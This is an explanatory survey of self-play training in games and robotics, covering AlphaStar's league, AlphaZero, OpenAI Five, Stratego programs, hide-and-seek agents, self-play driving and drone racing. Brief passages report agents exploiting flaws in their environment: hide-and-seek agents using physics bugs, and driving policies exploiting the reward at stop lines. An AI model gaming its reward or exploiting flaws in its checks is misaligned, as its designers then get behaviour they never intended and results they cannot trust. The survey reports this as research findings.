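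DI-engine's *starcraft player*, an open-source re-implementation, by default saves a league exploiter once it beats every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps. Each save comes with a 25% chance of a reset. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave the league's exploiters specific goals, and reports that they were much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters.

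### Favouring difficult opponents

Main agents and league exploiters chose their past opponents by prioritised fictitious self-play. Each opponent gets a weight based on $x$, the learner's win rate against it, and its share of the games is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. In the basic form described by Vinyals and colleagues, the weight is the opponent's win rate, $1-x$. Squaring this weight concentrates the games on the hardest opponents, while using $x(1-x)$ favours even matches.

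| Learner's win rate $x$ | Equal shares | $1-x$ | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 60% | 76% | 21% |

The last formula is the variance of the result, the earlier measure of how much an agent can learn from a match. The average variance per game is 0.143 with equal shares, 0.183 with the weight $x(1-x)$ and 0.127 with $(1-x)^2$. By that measure, squared weights are worse than drawing opponents at random, because they mostly select opponents that the agent will probably lose to. They are still worth using because an agent with no answer to one strategy can lose every match against an opponent that uses it. Early in training, when the agent can beat almost no strong opponents, evenly matched opponents are probably the better choice.

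All the weights in the table that depend on $x$ fall to zero for an opponent that never wins. The learner then stops playing that opponent, so the estimated win rate stays at 100% even if the learner forgets how to beat it. The program needs a separate way to retest old opponents to detect this.

### What each part of the league contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts separately in a simplified setting, with one map, Protoss against Protoss and at most $10^{10}$ training steps. They measured strength by Elo rating, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games. To check for forgetting, they also recorded the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. These runs had only main agents.

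| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, difficult ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half difficult past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against the pool gave a lead of only 21 Elo points over training against the latest version, or about 53% of games won, which alone hardly seems worth the trouble. The better reason to keep the pool is in the last column, which shows that the agent trained only against its latest version typically lost most of its games against at least one earlier version. Training only against past versions prevented this but produced much weaker players.

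Exploiters made more difference to strength. The main agents' rating rose from 1,540 to 1,693 with main exploiters, and to 1,824 when league exploiters were added too. A 284-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 84%. The same two additions raised a separate measure of how well the whole league resisted exploitation from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

Human data mattered most. Without it, the agent reached a rating of 149, well below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. The imitator scored 936 before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from that starting point raised the rating only to 1,020, but adding the penalty for departing from human play raised it to 1,400, and adding the human strategy summaries raised it to 1,540. The total gain from human data was about five times the gain from exploiters. In these experiments, competition did not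 make up for a lack of human data, though a much longer run might have narrowed the gap.

For the final test, DeepMind entered AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online ladder, under anonymous accounts. A professional player had approved its speed limits, including a cap of about 22 actions per five seconds. The imitator ranked above 84% of human players. After 44 days in the league, the three main agents were rated 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. These ratings placed them in Grandmaster, the ladder's highest division, and above 99.8% of ranked players. The final versions won 61 of 90 games.

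Because the accounts were anonymous, opponents could not study AlphaStar and plan against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. Their training results provide some evidence that it became harder to exploit. The main exploiters became less successful as training went on, and the main agents improved against held-out opponents trained to follow particular human strategies. However, the exploiters had limited training time and started from the same imitator as the agents they attacked, so they could easily have missed strategies that a person would find.

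### Comparing rules for choosing opponents

AlphaStar's tests covered one game and one kind of league. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (Zhong, Zhou and Peng, 2020) compared several rules for choosing opponents in three other games: soccer on a small grid, Gomoku (five in a row) on a 9 × 9 board, and sumo between simulated four-legged robots. The paper's own method trains a population of agents at the same time, and each learner faces whichever current member it does worst against. The table gives the average win rate of each method's final agents against those of the other methods, counting a draw as half a win.

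| Training opponent | Soccer | Gomoku | Sumo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 35.7% | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Best past version | 42.8% | 47.9% | 49.1% |
| Random past version | 20.2% | 40.7% | 49.2% |
| Hardest in a population of 4 | 60.8% | 53.7% | 50.0% |
| Hardest in a population of 6 (8 for sumo) | 58.5% | 56.0% | 51.4% |

Choosing random past versions as opponents worked worst in soccer and Gomoku, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the many games spent on weak opponents. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found that older versions worked better than the newest in sumo, but their agents started as beginners. Zhong and colleagues started their sumo robots from trained fighters, which may be why the choice of opponent made so little difference in their sumo experiments. Their Gomoku agents also had a head start, from imitating about 130,000 downloaded games.

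The advantage of the population is clear in soccer, where a population of four beat agents trained on their latest version in 69% of games. The source of the advantage is less clear, because no run used a population whose members chose opponents at random. The gain could come from picking the hardest opponent or from having several different learners. The comparison also counts games per agent, and a population of eight plays eight times as many in total. Sumo training took about 2.4 hours with the simpler rules, 10.8 with a population of four and 20.8 with eight. Zhong and colleagues point out that training eight separate agents with a simple rule would take about as long as training the population of eight. That comparison is fair if one wants eight agents, but someone who wants a single good wrestler needs more than eight times the training time to win 51% of matches.

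Keeping all past opponents did not do better in a more practical test either. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a wind farm with two turbines. A controller can turn the front turbine slightly out of the wind so that the slower air behind it misses the other one. An adversary falsifies the sensor readings, within limits such as 10 degrees for wind direction. The controller's reward is the farm's power output relative to leaving both turbines facing the wind, and the adversary receives the negative of that reward. The adversary therefore replaces the designers' guesses about sensor errors, but the reward is still hand-written.

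Quick and colleagues tried three ways of training the two sides. In an "arms race", each new controller trained only against the newest adversary, which had itself trained against the previous controller. In a "zoo", each new controller faced all earlier adversaries, and ordinary random noise, equally often. In simultaneous self-play, both sides learned at once. The team then tested the best controller from each method against the strongest adversaries from all three. In the worst case for each, the arms-race controller produced 7.9% more power than the baseline, while a controller trained only on random noise lost 39%.

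This is the opposite of what rock-paper-scissors would suggest, since an arms race throws away every earlier opponent. However, the winner was the seventh controller in its series, picked afterwards because it did best across the stored adversaries. The sixth had forgotten how to handle random noise, and the ninth how to work with accurate sensors. Keeping the newest controller could have meant ending up with one of those, so old opponents were useful for choosing a controller even though the winner had not trained against them. With accurate sensors or random noise, the zoo's controllers were the best in nearly every round, although they too forgot how to use accurate sensors after round eight. Quick and colleagues stress that results depend heavily on the random seed and would almost certainly differ with other seeds. The experiment gives stronger evidence that forgetting happens under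 several designs than that arms races are the best design.

### What a pool costs

Storing old policies takes few resources compared with training new ones. A league needs a lot of compute mainly because it trains extra learners. AlphaStar trained twelve learners, each on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, or about 46 chip-years in all. Nine of the twelve were exploiters, trained only to make the other three better. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an open-source attempt at the same design with one main agent and four exploiters, which generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and consumed the data at 1/30 of its speed.

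Playing against frozen copies also yields about half as much fresh experience per game. When a network plays its own latest version, it can learn from both sides, but against a frozen copy only the learner's side comes from the policy in training.

PSRO also needs a table of results between the policies in its pool. In a symmetric two-player game, a pool of $K$ policies has $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or 404,550 pairs for 900 policies. Playing a hundred games per pair, enough to estimate an even match to within about 5 percentage points (one standard error), would take about 40 million games. Each new policy must then be matched against every existing one. In a game with $n$ players, the full table has $K^n$ entries, so four players with 100 policies each would need 100 million. The parallel version of PSRO used for laser tag avoids storing the table by updating the mixture from individual games as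 they finish, and its memory grows only with $n^2K^2$. It also trains a fixed number of policies at once instead of waiting for each to finish. However, every learner works with slightly outdated copies of the others. Lanctot and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why the parallel version's exploitability levelled off in two-player poker.

Researchers are still trying to make PSRO more efficient. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove game simulation from the method, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of play it needs.

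## What has self-play achieved in board games and video games?

AlphaStar needed nine exploiters and a large collection of human games to reach Grandmaster level. Most other well-known self-play programs had much simpler opponent pools, and several played only against the latest version of themselves. Their rewards vary more than their opponent pools, from the result of the game alone to a list of 21 items with weights set by hand.

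### Backgammon

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, was the first major success of self-play. Its network took in a board position and estimated each side's chances of winning and of winning a gammon, which counts double. On its turn, the program chose the move that led to the position with the best estimate.

The program received the result only at the end of each game, so it used temporal-difference learning to adjust its estimates for earlier positions. After each turn, it moved its estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the current one. If it had rated a position at 60% and the next one at 50%, it lowered the first rating immediately. At the end of the game, it moved its last estimate towards the actual result. Over many games, these updates carried information about which endings win back to the opening positions.

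Version 2.1 of the backgammon program TD-Gammon trained on 1.5 million games against itself and finished one point behind the expert Bill Robertie over 40 games. In 1998 a later version lost a 100-game series to the world champion by 8 points. It lost 32 points through one mistake with the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes. The network had never trained with the cube, so hand-written formulas turned its estimates into doubling decisions.

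Human knowledge entered through the program's inputs, not its reward. The first version received only the raw board and reached the level of an intermediate player. Later versions also received features that experts use, such as the strength of a blockade, and soon surpassed every earlier backgammon program.

### How search gives every move its own target

In the simple update described earlier, a blunder in a won game gets as much credit as the move that won it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) and its successor AlphaZero reduced this problem by searching before each move. Their network gives each move $a$ a probability $p_a$ and estimates the final result as a value $v$.

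AlphaZero runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows moves to which the network assigns a high probability or that have led to good positions so far, with some preference for moves that earlier simulations rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaZero averages the network's value for that position into the score of every move on the path. The network is then trained to predict the share of simulations that went through each move.

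Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the second leads to better positions, so the moves receive 160, 560 and 80 simulations. Those shares, 20%, 70% and 10%, become the training target. With a step size of 0.1, one update changes the network's probabilities to about 48.7%, 31.4% and 19.9%. The second move's probability rises even if the player later loses the game through an unrelated mistake.

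The result of the game still matters, because it trains the value. Silver and colleagues give the quantity that training minimises as

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the result, $\pi_a$ is the share of simulations for move $a$, and the last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. The first term moves the value towards real results, and the second moves the probabilities towards the findings of the search. A more accurate value improves the next search, which then supplies better targets. All of this requires a program that can apply the rules exactly. This form of search also assumes that both players see the whole board.

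### From AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero

In AlphaGo Zero, the best network so far played all the training games, and a new network replaced it only after winning 55% of a test match against it. This margin made it unlikely that a network would pass by luck, since in a match of 400 games a network of exactly equal strength would win 55% only about one time in forty. But the test could not detect cycles. A learner that moved from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock would pass every time, because each new strategy beats the one before it.

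AlphaZero updates one network continually and uses the newest parameters to play both sides, without first testing them against the previous best version. The table shows how it was trained and the results of its 100-game matches, as Silver and colleagues report them.

| Game | Training games | Training time | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
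| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60, 0, 40 |

The short training times understate the computation involved, because 5,000 of Google's TPU chips generated the games, which comes to about five chip-years for chess alone. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs with evaluation formulas that people had written and tuned over many years. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero 80,000, but the two ran on different hardware, so the match does not compare the methods alone. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program that was both general and strong, since earlier programs relied on methods specific to one game.

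AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days of training, then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Such scores do not rule out serious weaknesses, and researchers later found ways to beat very strong Go programs.

### Letting results set the weights

A designer could reward many events in a video game, but it is hard to guess how much weight to give each one. DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents, described by Jaderberg and colleagues in 2019, learned these weights. In the game, two teams play in a three-dimensional maze, and the team that brings home more of the other's flags wins. People listed the events that could earn a reward, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, but each agent learned its own weights for them.

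Training had two loops. In the inner loop, each agent learned by reinforcement to maximize its own reward. In the outer loop, the program compared agents by how often they won, and weaker agents copied the networks and reward weights of stronger ones, with small random changes. An agent whose reward weights encouraged it to pick up flags without ever taking them home would lose matches, and those weights would tend to disappear, whereas the boat in CoastRunners had no outer loop to correct its reward.

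A population of 30 agents trained for about 450,000 games, serving as one another's teammates and opponents. In a tournament with 40 human players, the agents won more often than the strong humans. People still chose which game events could count toward the agents' rewards.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI's designers did set the weights by hand. Their program, OpenAI Five, played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) list 21 rewards. These are some of them:

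| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 to each hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 to each hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 to each hero on the team |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 to the hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 to the hero |
| Dying | −1 to the hero |
| Being in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 per second to the hero |

A kill carries a penalty because it also brings gold and experience, which have their own rewards, and the designers thought the total was too high without it. They built the list of rewards at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and changed it only slightly afterwards. They modelled it loosely on potential-based shaping but note that the guarantee of that method does not apply.

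The program also adjusted these rewards in three ways. It subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, which made the rewards zero-sum. As the game went on, it reduced every reward except the one for winning, to 60% after ten minutes and 22% after thirty, because late fights produce much larger rewards than early ones. Finally, it shared rewards within the team. The sharing level started at 0.3, because individual rewards made basic skills easier to learn, and rose during training to favour the team. If one hero earned 1 point and the other four earned nothing, the first initially received 0.76 and each of the others 0.06. By the end of training, all five received 0.2.

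The designers wanted all this because a match is long, at about 45 minutes or 20,000 decisions per hero. Training programs usually discount distant rewards, and with the 180-second horizon in OpenAI's baseline experiments, a reward 45 minutes away shrinks by a factor of $e^{15}$, or more than 3 million. A victory would have almost no effect on how the agent learned to open the game. A longer horizon fixes this, but the agent still has only one result from which to judge 20,000 decisions.

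Berner and colleagues also tried rewarding only the game's result, in a small run with a horizon of one hour. To their surprise, the agent learned to beat a scripted program consistently. It reached a rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, the scripted program about 100 and the version that beat the world champions 254. It learned much more slowly than with the full list of rewards, but the experiment was too small to show what rating a long run would have reached.

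The main program trained by playing against its newest and older versions for 180 days, spread over ten months. This used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, where a petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. In April 2019 the program beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. The match allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts chose which items the program bought.

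OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%), and 29 teams beat it. In 3,140 of its wins, the humans had abandoned the game, sometimes before it properly began. Without those games, the win rate is 99.0%. This is good evidence that OpenAI Five had no weaknesses that were easy to find, although four days gave players little time to search for harder ones.

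### Hidden pieces and steadier learning

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 starting hands in Texas hold'em. Because so much is hidden, an agent that trains only against its latest version should be at risk of cycling through strategies.

DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program of 2022, avoided cycles through regularisation and had no pool. Regularisation here means a pull towards a reference policy. Rock-paper-scissors shows why that helps. Near the equal mix, the standard update with step size $\eta$ multiplies the agent's distance from equilibrium by about $\sqrt{1+\eta^2/3}$, which is always more than 1. Adding a pull of strength $\alpha$ towards the equal mix changes the factor to

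$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\eta^2/3}}{1+\eta\alpha}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and no pull, the distance grows by about 18% over 100 updates. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it falls by 56% and the spiral turns inwards. Larger steps need a stronger pull. At $\eta = 1$, the same pull is too weak, and the distance grows by 5% with every update.

In rock-paper-scissors the equal mix is also the equilibrium, so the pull toward it does no harm. In most games the pull draws the agent away from the best policy. To correct for this, DeepNash lets learning settle, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and repeats. DeepMind (2022) describes its play as converging to a Nash equilibrium, though a trained network can only approximate one. DeepNash reached an all-time top-three place on Gravon, a large online Stratego platform. It received no rewards for intermediate skills and used no search.

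In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) instead trained their program, Ataraxos, by gradually reducing both the pull and the size of its updates. The agent stayed weak if the pull faded too slowly, but if it faded too fast, the agent improved quickly at first and then lost the randomness in its play, which often made it easy to exploit.

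The main training run used 163 million games and took one week on 16 H100 graphics processors. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash needed about 30 times as many games and 500 times the computing cost. Both programs learned from the results of games against themselves, so a more informative reward does not explain the difference.

Ataraxos also searches, but only in real matches. A second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each candidate move under many such guesses. The program then makes one more learning update for that single decision. The second network learned from self-play games, so it guesses as if the opponent arranged pieces much as Ataraxos does.

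Ataraxos still beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The series lasted three weeks, Niemeijer received a bonus for every win, and he knew the program would not adapt to him. These conditions made the series a better test of exploitability than a single exhibition match, though 20 games against one person is a small sample. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

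The same design set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and in dou dizhu, in which two players team up against a third. The equilibrium guarantees for two-player zero-sum games do not apply to either game, so only experiments show that the design works there.

### A video game with only wins and losses

A newer example comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players build armies on a grid and try to capture each other's general. Each player sees only the area around its own territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent that started from random play and used no human games. It played only against the current version of itself, and its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

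An untrained agent in this game has the same problem as the humanoid that must learn penalty kicks. On a normal map the generals are at least 17 steps apart, and random moves rarely capture one. The researchers therefore started with the generals only 2 to 6 cells apart and increased the distance each time the agent won at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random. This schedule is written by hand, but it changes the starting position, not the reward.

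For matches, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's parameters over training, which was consistently stronger than the newest network. This resembles the averaging in fictitious play, but averaging parameters does not have the same guarantee.

Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The agent then came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public ladder, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. In the first of those matches, a top player had 256 games to find a reliable way to win. The same group's earlier agent had imitated experts, received shaped rewards and trained against a population, yet reached only the top 25. The new agent also had a vastly faster simulator, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra methods did harm.

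### How much reward did people write?

The table sorts the systems from least to most hand-written reward. The last two columns cover the main alternative explanations for a system's success when its only reward is the result of the game.

| System | Reward besides the result | Search during training | Steps in a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | None | One move ahead | Tens |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | None | Yes, before every move | About 80 in chess, 150 in Go |
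| DeepNash and Ataraxos | None for game skills | No | Hundreds to over 1,000 |
| Generals.io agent | None, but a schedule of easier starts | No | Up to 2,048 |
| AlphaStar | Rewards for following human strategies | No | Thousands |
| Capture the Flag agents | A list of events with evolved weights | No | Thousands |
| OpenAI Five | 20 items with hand-set weights | No | About 20,000 |

Until recently, results suggested that rewarding only the outcome was enough mainly when games were short or the program could search. Backgammon, chess, shogi and Go fit this pattern, as did the three large video-game projects of 2019, which all trained on something besides the outcome. Stratego and Generals.io are exceptions. Ataraxos learned without search from games that averaged about 1,300 steps, although search later helped it win matches.

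Game length still matters, but it seems to matter because longer games take more computation. An agent can learn from the final result alone only if beginners sometimes win and the program can play enough games to average out the noise. Random play can finish a game of backgammon without help, but the Generals.io agent needed easier starts. Its simulator could run more than 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor. Dota 2 ran at about half its normal speed on tens of thousands of processor cores, so OpenAI had a lot to gain from anything that let the agent learn from fewer games.

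On this reading, OpenAI's shaped rewards saved time but may not have been necessary. The small run rewarded only for wins and losses supports that, but nobody has shown that the same approach would reach champion level in Dota 2. AlphaStar also had a different problem, which was discovering strategies such as the use of aircraft. A faster simulator would give such an agent more attempts, but its first clumsy attempts at a new strategy would be no more likely to win.

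## Can competition teach robots and vehicles to move?

To get their simulated athletes to stand and move, Bansal and colleagues adapted a shaped reward from earlier research on walking. In a race, a humanoid earned points equal to its forward speed at every time step, plus 5 if its body was above a set height and minus 5 otherwise. It lost small amounts for effort, hard impacts and distance from the goal. For sumo, the researchers dropped the speed term and deducted the wrestler's distance from the centre of the ring.

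This reward faded to zero over the first 500 rounds of updates, or 1,000 for penalty kicks. After that, the agents earned nothing for balance at each step, but balance still affected the result of a contest. A wrestler lost if its opponent knocked it to the ground. In another contest, a blocker that stopped a runner scored 1,000 points if it finished on its feet and none if it had fallen.

The researchers also trained agents that received the shaped reward throughout training, along with the reward for winning. These wrestlers learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. Goalkeepers learned to stay upright but not to defend the goal, and kickers carried the ball to the goal instead of shooting. These agents clearly lost to agents whose shaped reward had faded out.

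### How old should the opponents be?

Bansal and colleagues also varied how far back in training a sumo wrestler's opponents could come from, then matched the resulting wrestlers against one another. Some bouts were draws, so win and loss rates do not add up to 100%.

| Training opponents drawn from | Humanoid: wins | Humanoid: losses | Four-legged body: wins | Four-legged body: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
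| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Newest fifth of the history | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Newest half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against opponents from the whole history of past versions worked best for the four-legged robot, but for the humanoid it was hardly better than training against the latest version alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, while an untrained four-legged robot is still an obstacle in a small ring.

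Agents that trained for a long time against one opponent became too specialised. Training three policies together, each facing the others and their past versions, produced better humanoid wrestlers but made little difference to the four-legged ones. Opponents trained specifically to attack the published wrestlers could still beat them. Kickers that always trained with the ball in the same place could not kick it from elsewhere, but if its position varied widely from the start of training, they never learned to kick. Widening the range gradually solved both problems.

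### Tools that nobody rewarded

The hide-and-seek agents in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) are spheres that move by applying a force to themselves, so they do not have to learn to balance. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of the game, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

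After that, each hider receives 1 point at every step if the whole team is out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. This provides feedback more often than a reward for the final result would, but it includes no reward for using boxes or ramps. The only other term is a 10-point penalty for going too far outside the play area. Over hundreds of millions of games, the teams developed a series of strategies and counterstrategies.

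| New behaviour | Games played so far |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Start of training |
| Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it | 25 million |
| Seekers use a ramp to climb into the shelter | 100 million |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
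| Hiders lock all the boxes they are not using before they build | Later still |

Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps. The seekers got around them because the simulator lets agents propel themselves even when they aren't touching the floor, so a seeker standing on a box can grab it and move both of them. The last two strategies depend on this quirk, so they can count as either inventive tool use or exploitation of a bug. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists other exploits from the project. Hiders used the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. When there was no penalty for leaving the area, hiders occasionally took a box and kept running away with it.

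The sequence also depended on the environment's design. With one agent per team and no walls, only two stages appeared. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, they won by pushing the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and boxing them in. The researchers had expected the hiders to learn to build a large fort around the food, but this strategy made one unnecessary.

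### Do the skills carry over to other tasks?

Bansal and colleagues tested whether a humanoid trained to wrestle could withstand gusts of simulated wind with no opponent present. In the weakest wind they tried, it lasted an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained only to walk. In the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95. OpenAI's blog post about the project, *Competitive Self Play*, claims that walkers "would fall over immediately", but even in the strongest wind they lasted an average of 45 steps after the first gust, which came after 50 steps. The test shows that the wrestler could resist pushes from a new source, but it had been shoved throughout its training, so a walker trained with random pushes would have been a better comparison.

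Baker and colleagues ran broader tests. They trained their hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents previously rewarded for exploring unfamiliar situations.

- The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking several boxes in the right order, and placing boxes on marked sites.
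- On a test of remembering how many boxes had disappeared to each side, they did slightly worse than the explorers.
- When they had to build a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final score as agents that started from scratch but learned slightly more slowly.

The last result is surprising because the agents had built shelters in millions of games. On the two construction tasks, agents from the first stage of hide-and-seek, before any tool use, did about as well as those from later stages. The researchers suggest that the agents reused their general perception of the scene but could not separate their building skills from the game in which they had learned them. Memory for locations did improve with more hide-and-seek training, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first on the task of returning to the start.

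Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, try to keep skills separate from the beginning. They split the policy into two parts. Every ten steps, the upper part receives information about the whole game and selects one of five or six numbered skills. The lower part turns that number into movements, using only information about the agent's own body. Since the lower part receives no information about the opponent, each skill has to produce roughly the same behavior in every situation.

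The upper part is rewarded only for the game. The lower part also earns a bonus of $\log q(z\mid s)$, where $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability that a separate network, shown the body's state $s$, assigns to the selected skill $z$. The bonus is higher when the skills are easy to tell apart. The bonus does not specify which movements to learn, so the pressure to learn useful ones has to come from the game. In the two games for four-legged robots, sumo and fencing, falling over counts as a loss, so the rules again encourage balance.

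Agents train against saved copies of themselves, facing the latest copy 60–80% of the time and the older ones equally often in the remaining games. After training, the final policies won or drew more than half their games against every saved copy. Four people also played five games each against the sumo agent and won two of the 20. The more useful result is that people could replace the upper part of the policy and select the skills with buttons. They combined these skills to get through a maze and push a cube, with no further training of the agent. A person still has to decide which skill the new task needs, which was apparently the hard part for the hide-and-seek agents. The games also include boxing between simulated Unitree G1 humanoids, but win rates in simulation do not measure how well a physical G1 would box.

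### Learning to drive among copies

Driving has no winners or losers, but Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play to supply the other road users in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Driving simulators usually fill their streets with hand-written driver models, recorded traffic or models trained on human driving. In Gigaflow, the simulator these Apple researchers built, one network instead controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 per world, and learns from all their experience.

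Self-play replaced human driving data and scripted traffic, but people still wrote the reward by hand. Agents earn points for reaching their destination, avoiding collisions and staying centred in their lane. They lose points for running red lights or stop signs and for accelerating too hard or too abruptly.

Gigaflow used the current network for every driver and kept no pool of old versions. It gave each agent random weights for the parts of the reward and included them in the agent's input. An agent with a low weight for red lights is more willing to run them, and a few agents will even drive against the traffic. Drivers cannot see one another's weights, so each must allow for the chance that the next car won't stop. The random weights therefore provide some of the variety of an opponent pool.

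A full run covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in under ten days on eight graphics processors. Most of that driving was uneventful, so the program discarded the samples whose outcomes were close to the network's predictions, up to 80% of the total. After 90 million km, the agents could reliably merge from several blocked lanes into one, but they needed the full 1.6 billion km to learn to merge three streams of traffic at a road closure.

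The finished policy beat the previous best systems on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, although it had not trained on any of them and each earlier system had been built for one benchmark. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined these collisions and judged that only five, all in Waymax, were avoidable and the policy's fault. Many of the rest began with vehicles already overlapping or involved other road users that did not react.

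In these tests, a car-following formula controls the other vehicles, although the scenarios come from recorded traffic and the paper describes the tests as driving among human drivers. Each scenario lasts only 8–14 seconds. The most striking result, an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, comes from Gigaflow itself, where the researchers reduced the noise and set every driver to prioritise safety. It shows that careful copies of the policy can share a road with one another, which is much easier than sharing it with people.

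Later research suggests that this difference matters. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used Gigaflow's ideas to train policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with the aim of eventually driving there. The policies fell short of Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained drivers for $10^{11}$ steps and tested them among self-play drivers and in formula-controlled traffic. More training did not close the gap between the two settings, even with extra rewards for comfort and lane position. The paper credits Gigaflow's random reward weights with producing more general policies. *SPACeR* (2025) instead adds a reward for driving like a model trained on human data, because drivers that only maximise their own reward may behave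 in ways people cannot predict.

Apple's study took place entirely in simulation, so it did not measure how much performance would drop on a real road. It also avoided most of the problem of perception, because the network received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles instead of camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains from images and reports that the learned driving transfers to real-world observations once its perception has been adapted. This is closer to the conditions a real car faces, but benchmark results still do not show how a vehicle would behave in traffic that responds to it.

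### Racing real drones

Researchers have transferred competitive policies to real robots for football and small-scale car racing, though at low speeds or with only two competitors. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced up to four small drones at up to 22 metres per second. A race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates, and a collision could end it early.

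A drone trained alone for speed races poorly in a group. In simulation, four copies of such a policy all took the same fast line and had an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate. Four different policies trained together learned to avoid one another by taking different lines, but when each policy raced its own copies, the average share of the race completed dropped to about 60%. This is the same overfitting to training partners that Lanctot and colleagues found in laser tag.

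Geles and colleagues therefore trained one learner against two groups of opponents. Opponents came from the learner's own saved versions with 75% probability, with newer versions more likely to be chosen, and otherwise from a league of 20 policies. Four of the league policies had trained alone for speed and ignored other drones, and the other 16 came from different stages of training four policies together. Unlike AlphaStar's exploiters, the league members did not keep learning. Training took about 27 hours on one graphics processor.

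The learner also had an easier start. At first the other drones were invisible and it could fly through them, and the gates were twice their normal size. The program gradually introduced real opponents and shrank the gates.

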